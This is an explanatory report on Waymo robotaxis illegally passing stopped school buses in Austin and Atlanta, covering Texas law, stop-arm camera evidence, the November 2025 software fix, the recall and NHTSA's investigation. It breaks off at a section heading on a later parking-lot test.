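# Reports of Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses after the November 2025 software fix

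## School bus stop laws, bus cameras and federal vehicle recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the US government in December 2025 that it had already fixed a software fault that let its driverless cars pass stopped school buses. School districts in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, kept reporting such incidents. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, announced an investigation of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether and why the fix had failed. Most of the incidents happened after the month in which Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

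At the start of 2026, Waymo operated in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Miami, and with the ride-hailing company Uber in Austin and Atlanta (Evie Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). Most of the public reports of passed buses come from the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD). Their value as evidence depends on Texas traffic law and on how the district collects them.

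### The duty to stop, and to stay stopped

A school bus that is letting children on or off flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires drivers coming from either direction to stop before they reach the bus. They may not move again until the bus drives on, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the flashing lights are turned off. A car that stops for several seconds but passes the bus before then still breaks this law. This is relevant to the fault Waymo reported, in which cars stopped, or began to stop, and then set off too early.

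The exceptions are narrow. A driver does not have to stop for a bus on the other side of a road with separate roadways, or for a bus in a loading zone on a controlled-access highway where pedestrians may not cross. Roadways count as separate only if they are divided by a space closed to vehicles, a physical barrier, or a section built to impede traffic; a left-turn lane does not count. East Oltorf Street in Austin, where one of the later incidents took place, has two through-lanes each way and a left-turn lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents, classes it as non-divided in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A car there must stop for a bus picking up children at the opposite kerb, several lanes away.

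In Texas, a first conviction for illegally passing a stopped school bus carries a fine of $500 to $1,250, and a second within five years carries one of $1,000 to $2,000. If the driver causes serious injury, the offence becomes a Class A misdemeanor. A court can also suspend a repeat offender's licence for up to six months, though it isn't obvious whose licence it would suspend when nobody is driving.

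Other states' laws differ, mostly on oncoming traffic. NHTSA reviewed the state laws and found that every US jurisdiction requires drivers approaching a stopped school bus from behind to stop on any kind of road, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Releases Report on Nationwide Illegal School Bus Passing Laws*. The agency counted 42 states that also require oncoming drivers to stop on an undivided highway, and it noted that in some states this depends on the number of lanes. Blad reports that all 50 states and the District of Columbia require traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median. The two counts are consistent if the remaining eight states exempt oncoming drivers only on roads with more than two lanes.

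Washington does not require oncoming drivers to stop on a road with three or more lanes, and Ohio has a similar rule for four-lane roads, according to FindLaw. In Colorado, Louisiana, Nebraska, North Carolina and Utah, oncoming drivers on a multi-lane road need not stop if the road has a centre turn lane, according to Education Week (2023). New York requires drivers in both directions to stop, even on a road with a median. On a multi-lane street with a centre turn lane, an oncoming car may therefore lawfully pass the bus in Denver but must stop for it in Austin. A company that runs driverless cars in several states has to make sure they follow the local rule as well as recognise the bus.

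### From the camera to the ticket

Austin ISD catches violators with stop-arm cameras, which record vehicles that pass a bus while its stop arm is out. In 2024 the district equipped all 519 of its general and special education buses with camera systems from the contractor BusPatrol, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police department, described how the footage is reviewed in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Software identifies what appear to be illegal passes, and the footage goes automatically to BusPatrol. The company's staff watch the clips and forward only those they believe show an offence under the Transportation Code. District police then decide whether each clip shows a violation. If it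 does, a citation is posted to the vehicle's registered owner. That is usually a private person, who may not have been driving, but Waymo owns its robotaxis and so receives their citations.

The legal basis for these tickets is less clear than the procedure. BusPatrol's *School Bus Safety Laws* lists 30 states with stop-arm camera laws, and Texas is not among them. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, mentioned a letter about 19 Austin incidents that cited both the state code and the Austin City Code. This suggests that the mailed tickets are based at least partly on a city ordinance, so the fines Waymo pays may differ from those in the state code.

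Strictly, a violation is a recorded illegal pass and a citation is the ticket for it, but officials and reporters use the two words interchangeably. Pickford spoke of having "issued" more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, also told School Transportation News that there had been a little over 7,000 passes, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 a year before the cameras. He attributed the decrease to fewer repeat offenders. Both men were speaking around January 2026, halfway through a school year. If the 7,000 covers only the months since August, the annual number may not have fallen.

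The Austin record is strong evidence that a given Waymo car passed a given bus, because each violation is on video and was confirmed by a contractor's screener and a police reviewer. The count is a minimum, since reviewers can reject false alarms but can't add passes that the software never flagged. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found this event through its own fleet monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it.

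Buses without cameras are a larger gap, though by the district's account this gap does not affect Austin. In a district without cameras, a pass becomes known only if a bus driver or bystander reports it, or if the company finds and discloses it. A low count from such a district is therefore weak evidence that the cars stopped for school buses as required.

Stop-arm cameras are designed to catch violations, so there is no matching count of the times a Waymo car stopped and waited as it should. Twenty violations in a few hundred encounters would be alarming, but the same number in many thousands would be much less so. Footage from the outside of a bus also can't establish why a car moved.

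### Automated driving and remote assistance

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo rates its fifth-generation ADS, the one at issue here, as Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The NTSB describes a Level 4 system as one that does all of the driving and monitoring without human intervention, but only within a restricted area or set of conditions. No human has to stand ready to take over, and if something fails, the system is supposed to stop the car safely by itself.

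Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. A car that has stopped in front of something ambiguous can send a question to a remote agent and act on the reply, while the automated driving system (ADS) still does the driving. In one Austin incident in January 2026, the agent who replied was in Novi, Michigan.

It is hard to judge the software update from the violation count, because a car may pass a bus after its software misjudges the scene or after a person gives it a wrong answer. The stop-arm footage would look the same in both cases. To determine the cause, an investigator needs Waymo's records of what the car detected, what question it sent and what reply it received.

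### Preliminary evaluation, recall and recall query

A citation penalises the owner for one pass but does not change the software, which also drives the rest of the fleet. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Blad that federal law focuses on vehicle safety and leaves drivers' conduct to the states. A robotaxi's driver is part of the vehicle, so the same pass can be a traffic offence under Texas law and evidence of a defect under federal law. Federal law treats a defect as a safety matter if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash.

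NHTSA's first formal step is a preliminary evaluation. According to the agency's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), an investigator publishes a summary of the suspected problem, sends the manufacturer a letter demanding documents and data, and assesses whether the answers point to an unreasonable risk. NHTSA opened the Waymo case, PE25013, on 17 October 2025, based on a single media report of a car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA said it would examine how the automated driving system performs around stopped buses, how Waymo designed it to obey school bus laws, and how many similar incidents had occurred. The agency sent its demand for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), on 3 December.

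NHTSA can close a preliminary evaluation if the evidence is thin, or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a deeper inquiry that may include the agency's own vehicle tests. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18. A preliminary evaluation can also end in a recall, which the manufacturer usually files before the agency reaches a formal finding. If the manufacturer refuses, the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, to hear the company's case, decide that a defect exists and order the company to notify owners and provide a remedy.

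Most recalls happen without an order or even an investigation. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls, with only 88 formal investigations. News reports call such recalls "voluntary", and Waymo's was voluntary in that nobody had ordered it. But a manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. The report must describe the defect, the vehicles affected, the risk and the planned remedy.

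Ordinary cars are repaired after the manufacturer files a recall. The manufacturer writes to owners within 60 days, but they are not obliged to take their cars to a workshop. A company that owns its whole fleet and can replace the software itself may make the repair before filing. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, 25E084, on 10 December. By then all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new software, and there were no other owners to notify.

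Other Waymo recalls also followed updates to the cars. *Safety Recall NHTSA · 25E034000* dates the recall over collisions with gates and chains to 12 May 2025, more than four months after the last affected car had received its update. Another recall, in April 2026, came four days after an update that was only interim, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

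Whether an incident counts against the fix depends on when the car received the software update. The recall filing in December did not change how the cars drove. A car that passed a bus on 1 December 2025 was already running the updated software, so that is a post-fix incident even though no recall yet existed. Incidents between 5 and 17 November are unclear, because only some cars had the update. Dividing violations into "before" and "after the recall", as some news accounts do, sets the dividing date more than three weeks too late.

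A recall query is an investigation of an earlier recall. NHTSA can use one to check whether owners received proper notice and whether the remedy was adequate. For Waymo, the open question is whether the update fixed the problem, not whether owners were notified. The agency also intends to determine what caused the later incidents. This is a separate question because Waymo's filing describes one mechanism, and an update could remove it completely while cars kept passing buses for another reason.

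NHTSA aims to complete a recall query within eight months, which for this one means by about July 2027. If the evidence is unfavorable to the company, the strongest measure in the U.S. Code is an order to take specified action, which the Secretary of Transportation must issue after deciding, following a hearing, that a manufacturer has not reasonably met its duty to remedy a defect. The same section entitles owners to a replacement or a refund when a repair is inadequate, but that is of little use when the manufacturer owns the vehicles.

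The NTSB has none of these powers. It investigates the school bus incidents as it would a plane crash, by reconstructing what happened, determining the probable cause and issuing recommendations, which Waymo could lawfully decline to follow. Both Waymo and Austin ISD are formal parties to the investigation. The NTSB's account of a single incident can be much more detailed than a ticket or a recall filing, and can include the question a car sent to its remote agent and the agent's answer.

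## The first incidents, the software defect and the fix, September to November 2025

### The Atlanta bus

On 22 September 2025 a school bus stopped in Atlanta with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out on the left. Its crossing control arm, a long bar that keeps children from walking too close to the front bumper for the driver to see them, was also extended. A Waymo car with no safety operator aboard approached from a side street, perpendicular to the right side of the bus, where children were getting off.

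According to the document that opened NHTSA's investigation, the car first stopped, then turned briefly to the right to avoid hitting the bus's right front end. It then turned left to pass in front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm and coming near the children. It turned further left and drove along the whole left side of the bus, past the extended stop arm.

In September, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). O'Kane (2025), in *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*, dates the footage to early October, which conflicts with both a September broadcast and NHTSA's date for the incident.

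Waymo told Reuters (Sriram and Shepardson, 2025) that its car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. The company said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car drove slowly around the front of the bus and kept a safe distance from the children. O'Kane asked whether the car could see the students or the crossing control arm, and Waymo did not immediately answer.

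The explanation is plausible for the moment the car set off, because the bus hides its stop arm from anything on its right and its red lights face forwards and backwards. It is less plausible for the rest of the manoeuvre, when the car crossed in front of the bus, where the front lights point, and drove past the stop arm at close range. A human driver leaving the same driveway could also have worked out from the children and the control arm that the bus was unloading.

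NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October with one report on file and no crashes or injuries. It estimated that 2,000 vehicles used the same automated driving system. Waymo's cars had driven their 100 millionth mile in July and were adding about two million miles a week. Based on that mileage and its contacts with the company, NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be "high".

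News of the Atlanta incident prompted Austin ISD to review its bus footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Assistant police chief Travis Pickford told the station that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car passing them. By late October the district had counted 12 illegal passes by Waymo cars. If Austin's drivers did not report these passes, drivers in districts without bus cameras may not have reported similar ones either.

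When NHTSA announced the investigation on 20 October, Waymo said it had already improved how its cars stop for school buses and would make further improvements in its next software release. The recall filing does not mention any such change before November. Waymo may therefore have tried to improve the behaviour at least once before the November fix.

### How the defect worked

Waymo's recall filing attributes the fault to two parts of the software that worked badly together. One was a long-standing set of features for keeping out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The other was new. The filing describes this sequence:

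1. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. Broad deployment to the fleet followed in mid-September.
2. A car running this software approached a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, and stopped or began to stop, as it should.
3. While the car was yielding, the ADS determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
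4. The features for keeping clear of priority vehicles then took effect, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

The filing does not specify which prediction went wrong. The software may have predicted that the stopped bus would pull away, since a car can hardly obstruct a bus that stays stopped. The "other priority vehicle" could be a city bus waiting behind the Waymo car.

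Keeping clear of buses is sensible in ordinary traffic, and according to the filing, those features had not caused this behaviour before the August release. Programmers call this kind of fault a regression, which means that a change to one part of a program breaks something that used to work, often in another part. Regressions are difficult to catch because the changed part can pass tests on its own. Here the new prediction method could have been better on average but still wrong beside a stopped school bus.

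The first event that Waymo attributes to the defect happened on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, but the descriptions differ. In the filing, the car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, while NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car stopped. The filing does not name a city. According to the filing, Waymo found the event through its own fleet monitoring, whereas NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report.

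Waymo's explanations also differ. The defect in the filing affects a car that is already yielding to a school bus, but Waymo said the car in Atlanta could not see the bus's signals to yield. The two accounts could still describe one event if the car stopped because the bus was in its way and the software then treated the car as an obstruction. If they describe separate events, the filing may not explain the incident that started the federal investigation.

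In its information request of 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to give the causes and failure mechanisms of the behaviour and to include its assessment of the Atlanta incident. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow the agency to calculate a failure rate. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply.

### What the November update changed

According to the filing, Waymo's engineers found the defect in October while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses with their stop arms out. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the correction as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo then validated the software, though the filing does not describe how, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

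Koopman and other critics have asked whether Waymo acted only under outside pressure, and these dates do not show whether it did. The committee met 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation and one day after Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to demand action. Waymo's monitoring had recorded the 5 mph event in September, but the company connected it to the defect only later.

The update is supposed to make a car stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if the ADS calculates that the car is in another vehicle's way. The filing does not say that Waymo withdrew or corrected the new prediction method. The ADS may still make the same wrong prediction, but it should no longer act on it beside a school bus.

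The new order of priority changes what the car does only if the ADS detects the bus's flashing lights in time. Waymo attributed the Atlanta incident to this kind of detection failure. The same release contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, which may have included better detection, but the filing does not describe them.

The unnamed enhancements also make the update harder to evaluate. If violations had fallen sharply after 17 November, outsiders could not have told whether the new priority rule or another change caused the drop.

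The recall covers 3,067 vehicles, many more than NHTSA's estimate of 2,000 or the "more than 1,500" that Waymo had given for its robotaxi fleet. The total includes every vehicle capable of driverless operation that ran the affected software. The filing puts the share with the defect at 100 per cent, which is normal for a software fault because every copy of the program is the same, and does not imply that every car passed a stopped school bus.

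Waymo reported no collisions related to the defect. It acknowledged that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than remaining stopped, but added that the sensors for detecting pedestrians and avoiding crashes kept working throughout. That affects how likely a car was to hit a child it could see, but a child who steps out from behind the bus is harder to avoid. The duty to stop protects that child without depending on a driver's reactions.

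On 24 November, a week after the rollout ended, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. According to the recall filing, the company's Safety Board decided to file one on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The engineers had identified the behaviour in October. Whether the five-day reporting deadline began before the board's decision depends on when Waymo should have recognised the behaviour as a safety defect.

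### Twelve citations and 19 violations

Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. Austin ISD alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. Waymo knew about all 19 before it filed, because Austin ISD had enclosed a record of them with its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

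Austin ISD had counted 12 violations when it wrote to Waymo on 29 October. The 12 citations in the recall filing cannot be the same 12, because they run until mid-November.

Even if all 12 citations in the filing came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations remain unexplained. More are unexplained if some of the citations came from Atlanta, where police also sent Waymo notices for passing school buses.

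Some of the seven incidents may have happened too early for the defect to be the cause. The Austin videos run from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The faulty release is dated a day after that period began, and most of the fleet did not have it until about four weeks into the period.

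If all seven violations happened before 25 September and the other 12 were the ones in the filing, Austin would have had about 1.3 violations a week before that date and 1.6 a week after it. The numbers are small, but Waymo cars would have been passing Austin's buses nearly as often before the first citation that the company attributes to the defect as after it. If some of the seven came later, cars were passing buses for other reasons while the defect was active. In either case there was probably a second cause, unless the defect produced some violations that Waymo did not attribute to it.

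Evidence from outside Austin also suggests the problem began before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports a series of cases in Atlanta going back to May. The filing's phrase "increased rates" implies some passes happened before the increase.

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the software issue had "contributed to" incidents in which a car slowed or stopped and then drove on. The company did not say that the issue had caused all of the violations.

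### Cars that did not stop

Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos". He writes that in many of the incidents the car did not visibly slow down or stop, so a defect that makes stopped or stopping cars start moving again would not explain them. In at least one case the car stopped only when it was almost past the bus.

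He also doubts the explanation of why the cars that did stop then moved off. They generally did not reposition themselves as a car would to clear a path for the bus. They also had no reason to get out of its way, because a bus with its door open and its lights flashing is not about to move. This last point is a good criticism of the design, but it doesn't show that the filing is wrong. Waymo says the software made a bad prediction, which is consistent with the cars having no good reason to move.

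Koopman's essay discusses incidents up to 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished installing the fix. A video from that January can't show what was wrong with the software in October. KXAN, a local television station, reviewed the first 19 Austin videos, and its review, which appears in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, is better evidence of the original defect.

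KXAN found three kinds of behaviour. Some cars did not stop for the bus. Some passed the first of the bus's two stop arms, stopped abruptly alongside it, and then passed the second. Others stopped briefly, then drove around the bus seconds later with the stop arm still out. Children were visible in six of the videos. KXAN did not say how many cars did each, so its review can't show what share of the violations the defect explains. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* likewise reports that the cars slowed or stopped first in "some cases".

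The incidents in which cars stopped and then set off fit the filing well. On South First Street on 14 November, one car waited while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road. The last of the 12 citations in the filing is for an incident on that date, so Waymo may have attributed the South First Street incident to the defect.

The defect could explain only part of the behaviour of the cars that stopped between the two stop arms. It might explain why they moved off again, but they had already passed one extended stop arm before stopping, which is a violation whatever they did next. The late stops suggest that the software was slow to recognise the bus's signals or to respond to them. A rule that keeps stopped cars stationary would not prevent them from passing the first arm.

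Cars that never stopped are the strongest evidence for Koopman's objection, though the defect could still explain some of them. The filing covers cars that were "stopping" as well as those that had stopped, and in its first known event the car never went below 5 mph. If a car began to brake some distance from the bus and then sped up again, the bus camera's footage might show it only driving past. But the defect can hardly explain a car that approached at a steady speed and never braked. The car's own speed record would show whether it had braked, which bus footage alone may not.

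The filing's explanation also fits the Atlanta footage poorly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained video of the incidents and saw a Waymo car cross a double yellow line at least three times to go around a school bus. A car waiting behind a bus is not blocking it, so overtaking would not clear the bus's path. The explanation could apply only if the ADS wrongly calculated that the car was obstructing the bus, or if another priority vehicle was behind the car.

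Koopman suggests, in what he labels speculation, that the fault instead came from a major change to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. The filing mentions only a new method of prediction. But it supports his related argument that most of Waymo's 100 million miles were driven on earlier software and are therefore weak evidence about the current version. Waymo itself says that a release in August 2025 introduced a fault around school buses that earlier versions did not have.

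He has less support for counting the November fix and the December recall as two failed attempts to solve the problem, because the recall added no new software. There were two attempts only if the improvements Waymo mentioned on 20 October count as the first.

The recall addresses a narrower problem than the one the school districts reported. In November 2026 NHTSA still described the defect as cars passing a school bus "after initially slowing or stopping", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA's December 2025 information request was broader, covering any pass while the stop arm was out, including by a car that had never slowed down.

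## Violations reported while the fix was being installed and the recall filed, November and December 2025

### Waymo's assurance and the district's reply

On 29 October 2025, after Austin ISD had found 12 violations, its lawyers asked Waymo to act immediately and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, according to NewsNation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) puts the tickets at $300 each, so the $2,100 covered seven tickets. Assistant police chief Travis Pickford later told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo paid every ticket on time, so those seven may not yet have been due.

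Waymo replied on 5 November. According to the television station KXAN, which obtained the correspondence, Waymo said it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behave around school buses. Austin ISD described the same letter as an assurance that updates were "in place to resolve the issue", which is a stronger claim. If the district's description is accurate, the assurance was premature, because installation had begun only that day and would take up to 12 days to reach some cars.

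On 17 November Waymo told the district that it had fixed the problem, according to Community Impact, a Texas local news publisher. They exchanged emails the next day. Over the following two days the district learned of three more violations, which took its total from 16 to 19.

Its lawyers wrote again on 20 November, saying that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". They said that Waymo cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week and that five of the 19 had happened after the letter of 5 November. Their example matches the South First Street incident of 14 November, in which a car set off while a student was still in the road. They added that the car then drove through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

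### The five disputed violations

The five violations happened after Waymo's letter but before Waymo finished installing the fix. The latest of the district's 19 videos is from 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so the three violations the district learned of after 18 November must also have happened before the rollout was complete.

Several news reports said otherwise. Electrek, a website that covers electric vehicles, wrote that the five incidents came after the November update "had taken place". *Feds investigate Waymo robotaxis for reportedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025) dated the fix to 17 November and placed the five incidents after it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* gave the same date and then mentioned "five more incidents" in November, which a reader could easily take to mean after the 17th. The Reuters story in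 KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* was more careful, saying that the incidents occurred after Waymo *said* it had made updates.

It is harder to tell whether any of the five cars already had the new software. The district enclosed a record of the violations with its letter, but the copy NHTSA posted does not include that record. KXAN's report gives dates for two of the five violations, the one on South First Street and one in north Austin on 12 November, when a car passed a bus as students crossed the street. Even a complete list of dates would not show which software version each car had.

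In its recall filing, Waymo attributed at least one citation from 14 November to the original defect, in which a car that was yielding to a bus set off again too early. Waymo describes the defect as affecting cars that had not yet received the remedy. If Waymo's attribution is right, at least one car was still running the old software nine days after the company wrote to reassure the district. Outsiders can't rule out that the car had the update and the update did not work, because Waymo has not published installation dates for individual cars.

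The rate of violations in Austin did not fall as the update spread. Austin ISD recorded 14 violations in the 11 weeks before 5 November, about 1.3 a week, and then five in ten days. With so few violations, the increase could be chance. The filing does not give the order in which cities were updated, so Waymo may also have updated its Austin cars late in the rollout. But the figures are not evidence that the update was already helping in Austin by mid-November.

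Installing software in stages is a sensible precaution. If an update has a fault, as Waymo's August release did, the company can find it on a few cars before it reaches all of them. But the old fault also stays on the road for longer. The district's complaint that the updates were not working "as quickly as required" is therefore fair even if none of the five cars had received the update yet. To show that the updates were not working "as intended", the district needed evidence from updated cars, which it did not yet have.

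### The requested pause

In its letter of 20 November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district wanted confirmation by close of business the same day and said it was considering legal action.

The district had few ways to enforce this. Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, according to The Texas Tribune, and new state rules requiring operators to get authorisation were not due to take effect until May 2026. If Waymo refused, the district could go to court or hope that NHTSA would intervene.

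Waymo responded on 20 November by asking to meet the district's leaders in person. When KXAN asked whether it would agree to the pause, the company said only that it believed its updates had meaningfully improved performance. Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and declined that request."

Pickford later told The Texas Tribune that Waymo gave this refusal at a meeting in November, where its representatives initially denied that the cars posed a threat to students. He said the company issued its software update after meeting the district. But according to the recall filing, installation began on 5 November, before the district demanded a pause in writing. Either there was an earlier meeting or Pickford had the order wrong.

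Waymo told reporters that in the Austin incidents its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". This may be literally true of the South First Street incident, where the student had crossed in front of the car and was in another lane when it moved. But a child who has just left a car's path can turn back, and other children may follow. Waymo's description is also hard to reconcile with several videos seen by FOX 7 Austin, in which Waymo cars kept accelerating past buses while students were getting on and off.

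The case for a pause was strongest between 5 and 17 November, when Waymo knew about the defect and some of its cars still had it. By the time the district asked for one, every car had the new software. If the defect had been the only cause and the update had worked, a pause was no longer needed to protect children from it. The district could reasonably reply that Waymo had told it once before that updates were in place, and five violations had followed. Neither side had much evidence about the updated cars, because the rollout had ended only three days earlier.

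On 24 November, NHTSA's Topka emailed Waymo about the possibility of a recall and asked whether it had stopped operating during the hours the district requested, or planned to. She did not ask Waymo to stop, nor did she endorse the district's demand in the email.

### The incident of 1 December

On Monday 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, a camera on an Austin ISD bus recorded another Waymo car passing the bus while students were boarding. It was the 20th violation in the district that school year and the earliest publicly documented incident after the fix.

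District police chief Wayne Sneed told FOX Business that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for "nearly a full minute" before the car passed. That rules out the possibility that the lights came on when the car was already too close to stop. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about half a mile in a minute, so unless this one was already waiting near the bus, the lights were flashing long before it arrived.

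WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) describes a December video from an Austin bus. It is almost certainly the same one, since the district's count still stood at 20 when Waymo filed its recall. The car drove past the bus, stopped briefly only after the violation, and then drove off.

The car seems to have yielded only once it was too late, like the earlier Austin cars that stopped abruptly after passing one of a bus's stop arms. This suggests that the car was slow to recognize the bus or respond to its signals, though a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent could also have sent it past. The incident does not look like the defect in Waymo's filing, in which a car yields to the bus and the software then wrongly classifies the car as being in the way. Neither Waymo nor the district has published a cause.

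Sneed concluded that the November changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns". If Waymo was right that it had updated every car, the incident shows that an updated car could still pass a stopped bus. It does not show that the original defect remained, and one violation is too few to tell whether the cars had become better or worse overall.

The lack of known Austin violations between 14 November and 1 December is equally weak evidence that the fix had helped. Because of Thanksgiving, that period included at most eight school days. At the district's average of 1.5 violations a week, about two would have been expected in that time, so the gap could easily have occurred by chance.

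On 4 December district officials showed Waymo the video and asked again for a pause. Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", a district spokesperson told Community Impact. In November Waymo could argue that the recorded violations came from cars with old software, but the violation in this video did not.

### NHTSA's information request

NHTSA had sent Waymo a formal information request on 3 December as part of the preliminary evaluation it opened on 17 October. FOX Business reported that the agency had "opened an investigation", and CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo* called it an expansion. The request brought the Austin violations into the inquiry because NHTSA asked about every similar incident in the three years up to the date of the letter, a period that includes 1 December.

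Several of the agency's 12 requests would help answer questions that the bus videos leave open. For each incident, Waymo had to give the car's software version in enough detail to identify individual updates. The agency could use this information to determine which of the five disputed violations involved cars that had the fix.

Waymo also had to supply video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it. NHTSA wanted a synchronised rendering of the path the ADS had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. These records would directly test the company's explanation. If the defect caused an incident, they should contain a prediction that led the software to treat the car as an obstruction, and they would look different if the car had never registered the bus's signals.

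NHTSA also asked what role remote assistance plays when a car encounters a stopped school bus, and what criteria the ADS or a remote agent uses to decide whether the car can proceed. It asked when each driverless car had requested assistance, and for any video of that assistance. It also asked whether Waymo had taken any cars off the road after an incident or restricted where they could drive.

To trace earlier attempts at a fix, the agency asked Waymo to list every relevant design change since 4 March 2020, with the date, the reason and the vehicles that received it. It also asked about changes Waymo might make in the next 120 days. A full answer would therefore identify the improvements Waymo mentioned in October and show whether it was already preparing another update to follow November's.

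Waymo could request an extension of the 20 January deadline but would still have to submit whatever it had by then. If it did not answer fully and on time, it could face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

No reply from Waymo to this request is public. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, but they must then also provide a redacted version. The public copy of Waymo's response in a separate investigation, PE26001, is blank where its answer about complaints and citations should be. When NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, it marked Waymo's count of school bus incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny. The agency therefore seems to have received at least some figures from Waymo, but outsiders cannot use them to check the company's account.

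### The recall announcement

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, the day after the 20th violation. The company announced it on the evening of Friday 5 December and expected to file the notice early the following week, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Waymo told reporters it considered the November updates sufficient and would not suspend service during the hours the district had requested. The company also said nobody had reported an injury related to the recall, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*.

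Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the recall related to "appropriately slowing and stopping" around school buses. That wording would cover a car that failed to stop at all, but the filing five days later described a narrower defect. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have thought the recall covered everything in the Austin videos.

Waymo did not mention the 1 December incident in its 10 December filing. The latest of the 12 citations it linked to the defect was from 14 November, although the district had shown the company video of the December incident six days before the filing. Waymo may have decided that the car had a different fault, in which case the filing was accurate but the remedy was not designed for what that car did. If Waymo was still looking for the cause, it reported the remedy as complete before it knew whether the remedy had failed. The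 company told Community Impact that it was still investigating and would make further updates as needed.

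## The Austin parking-lot test and the violations that followed, December 2025 to March 2026

### Seven buses, two cars and four hours

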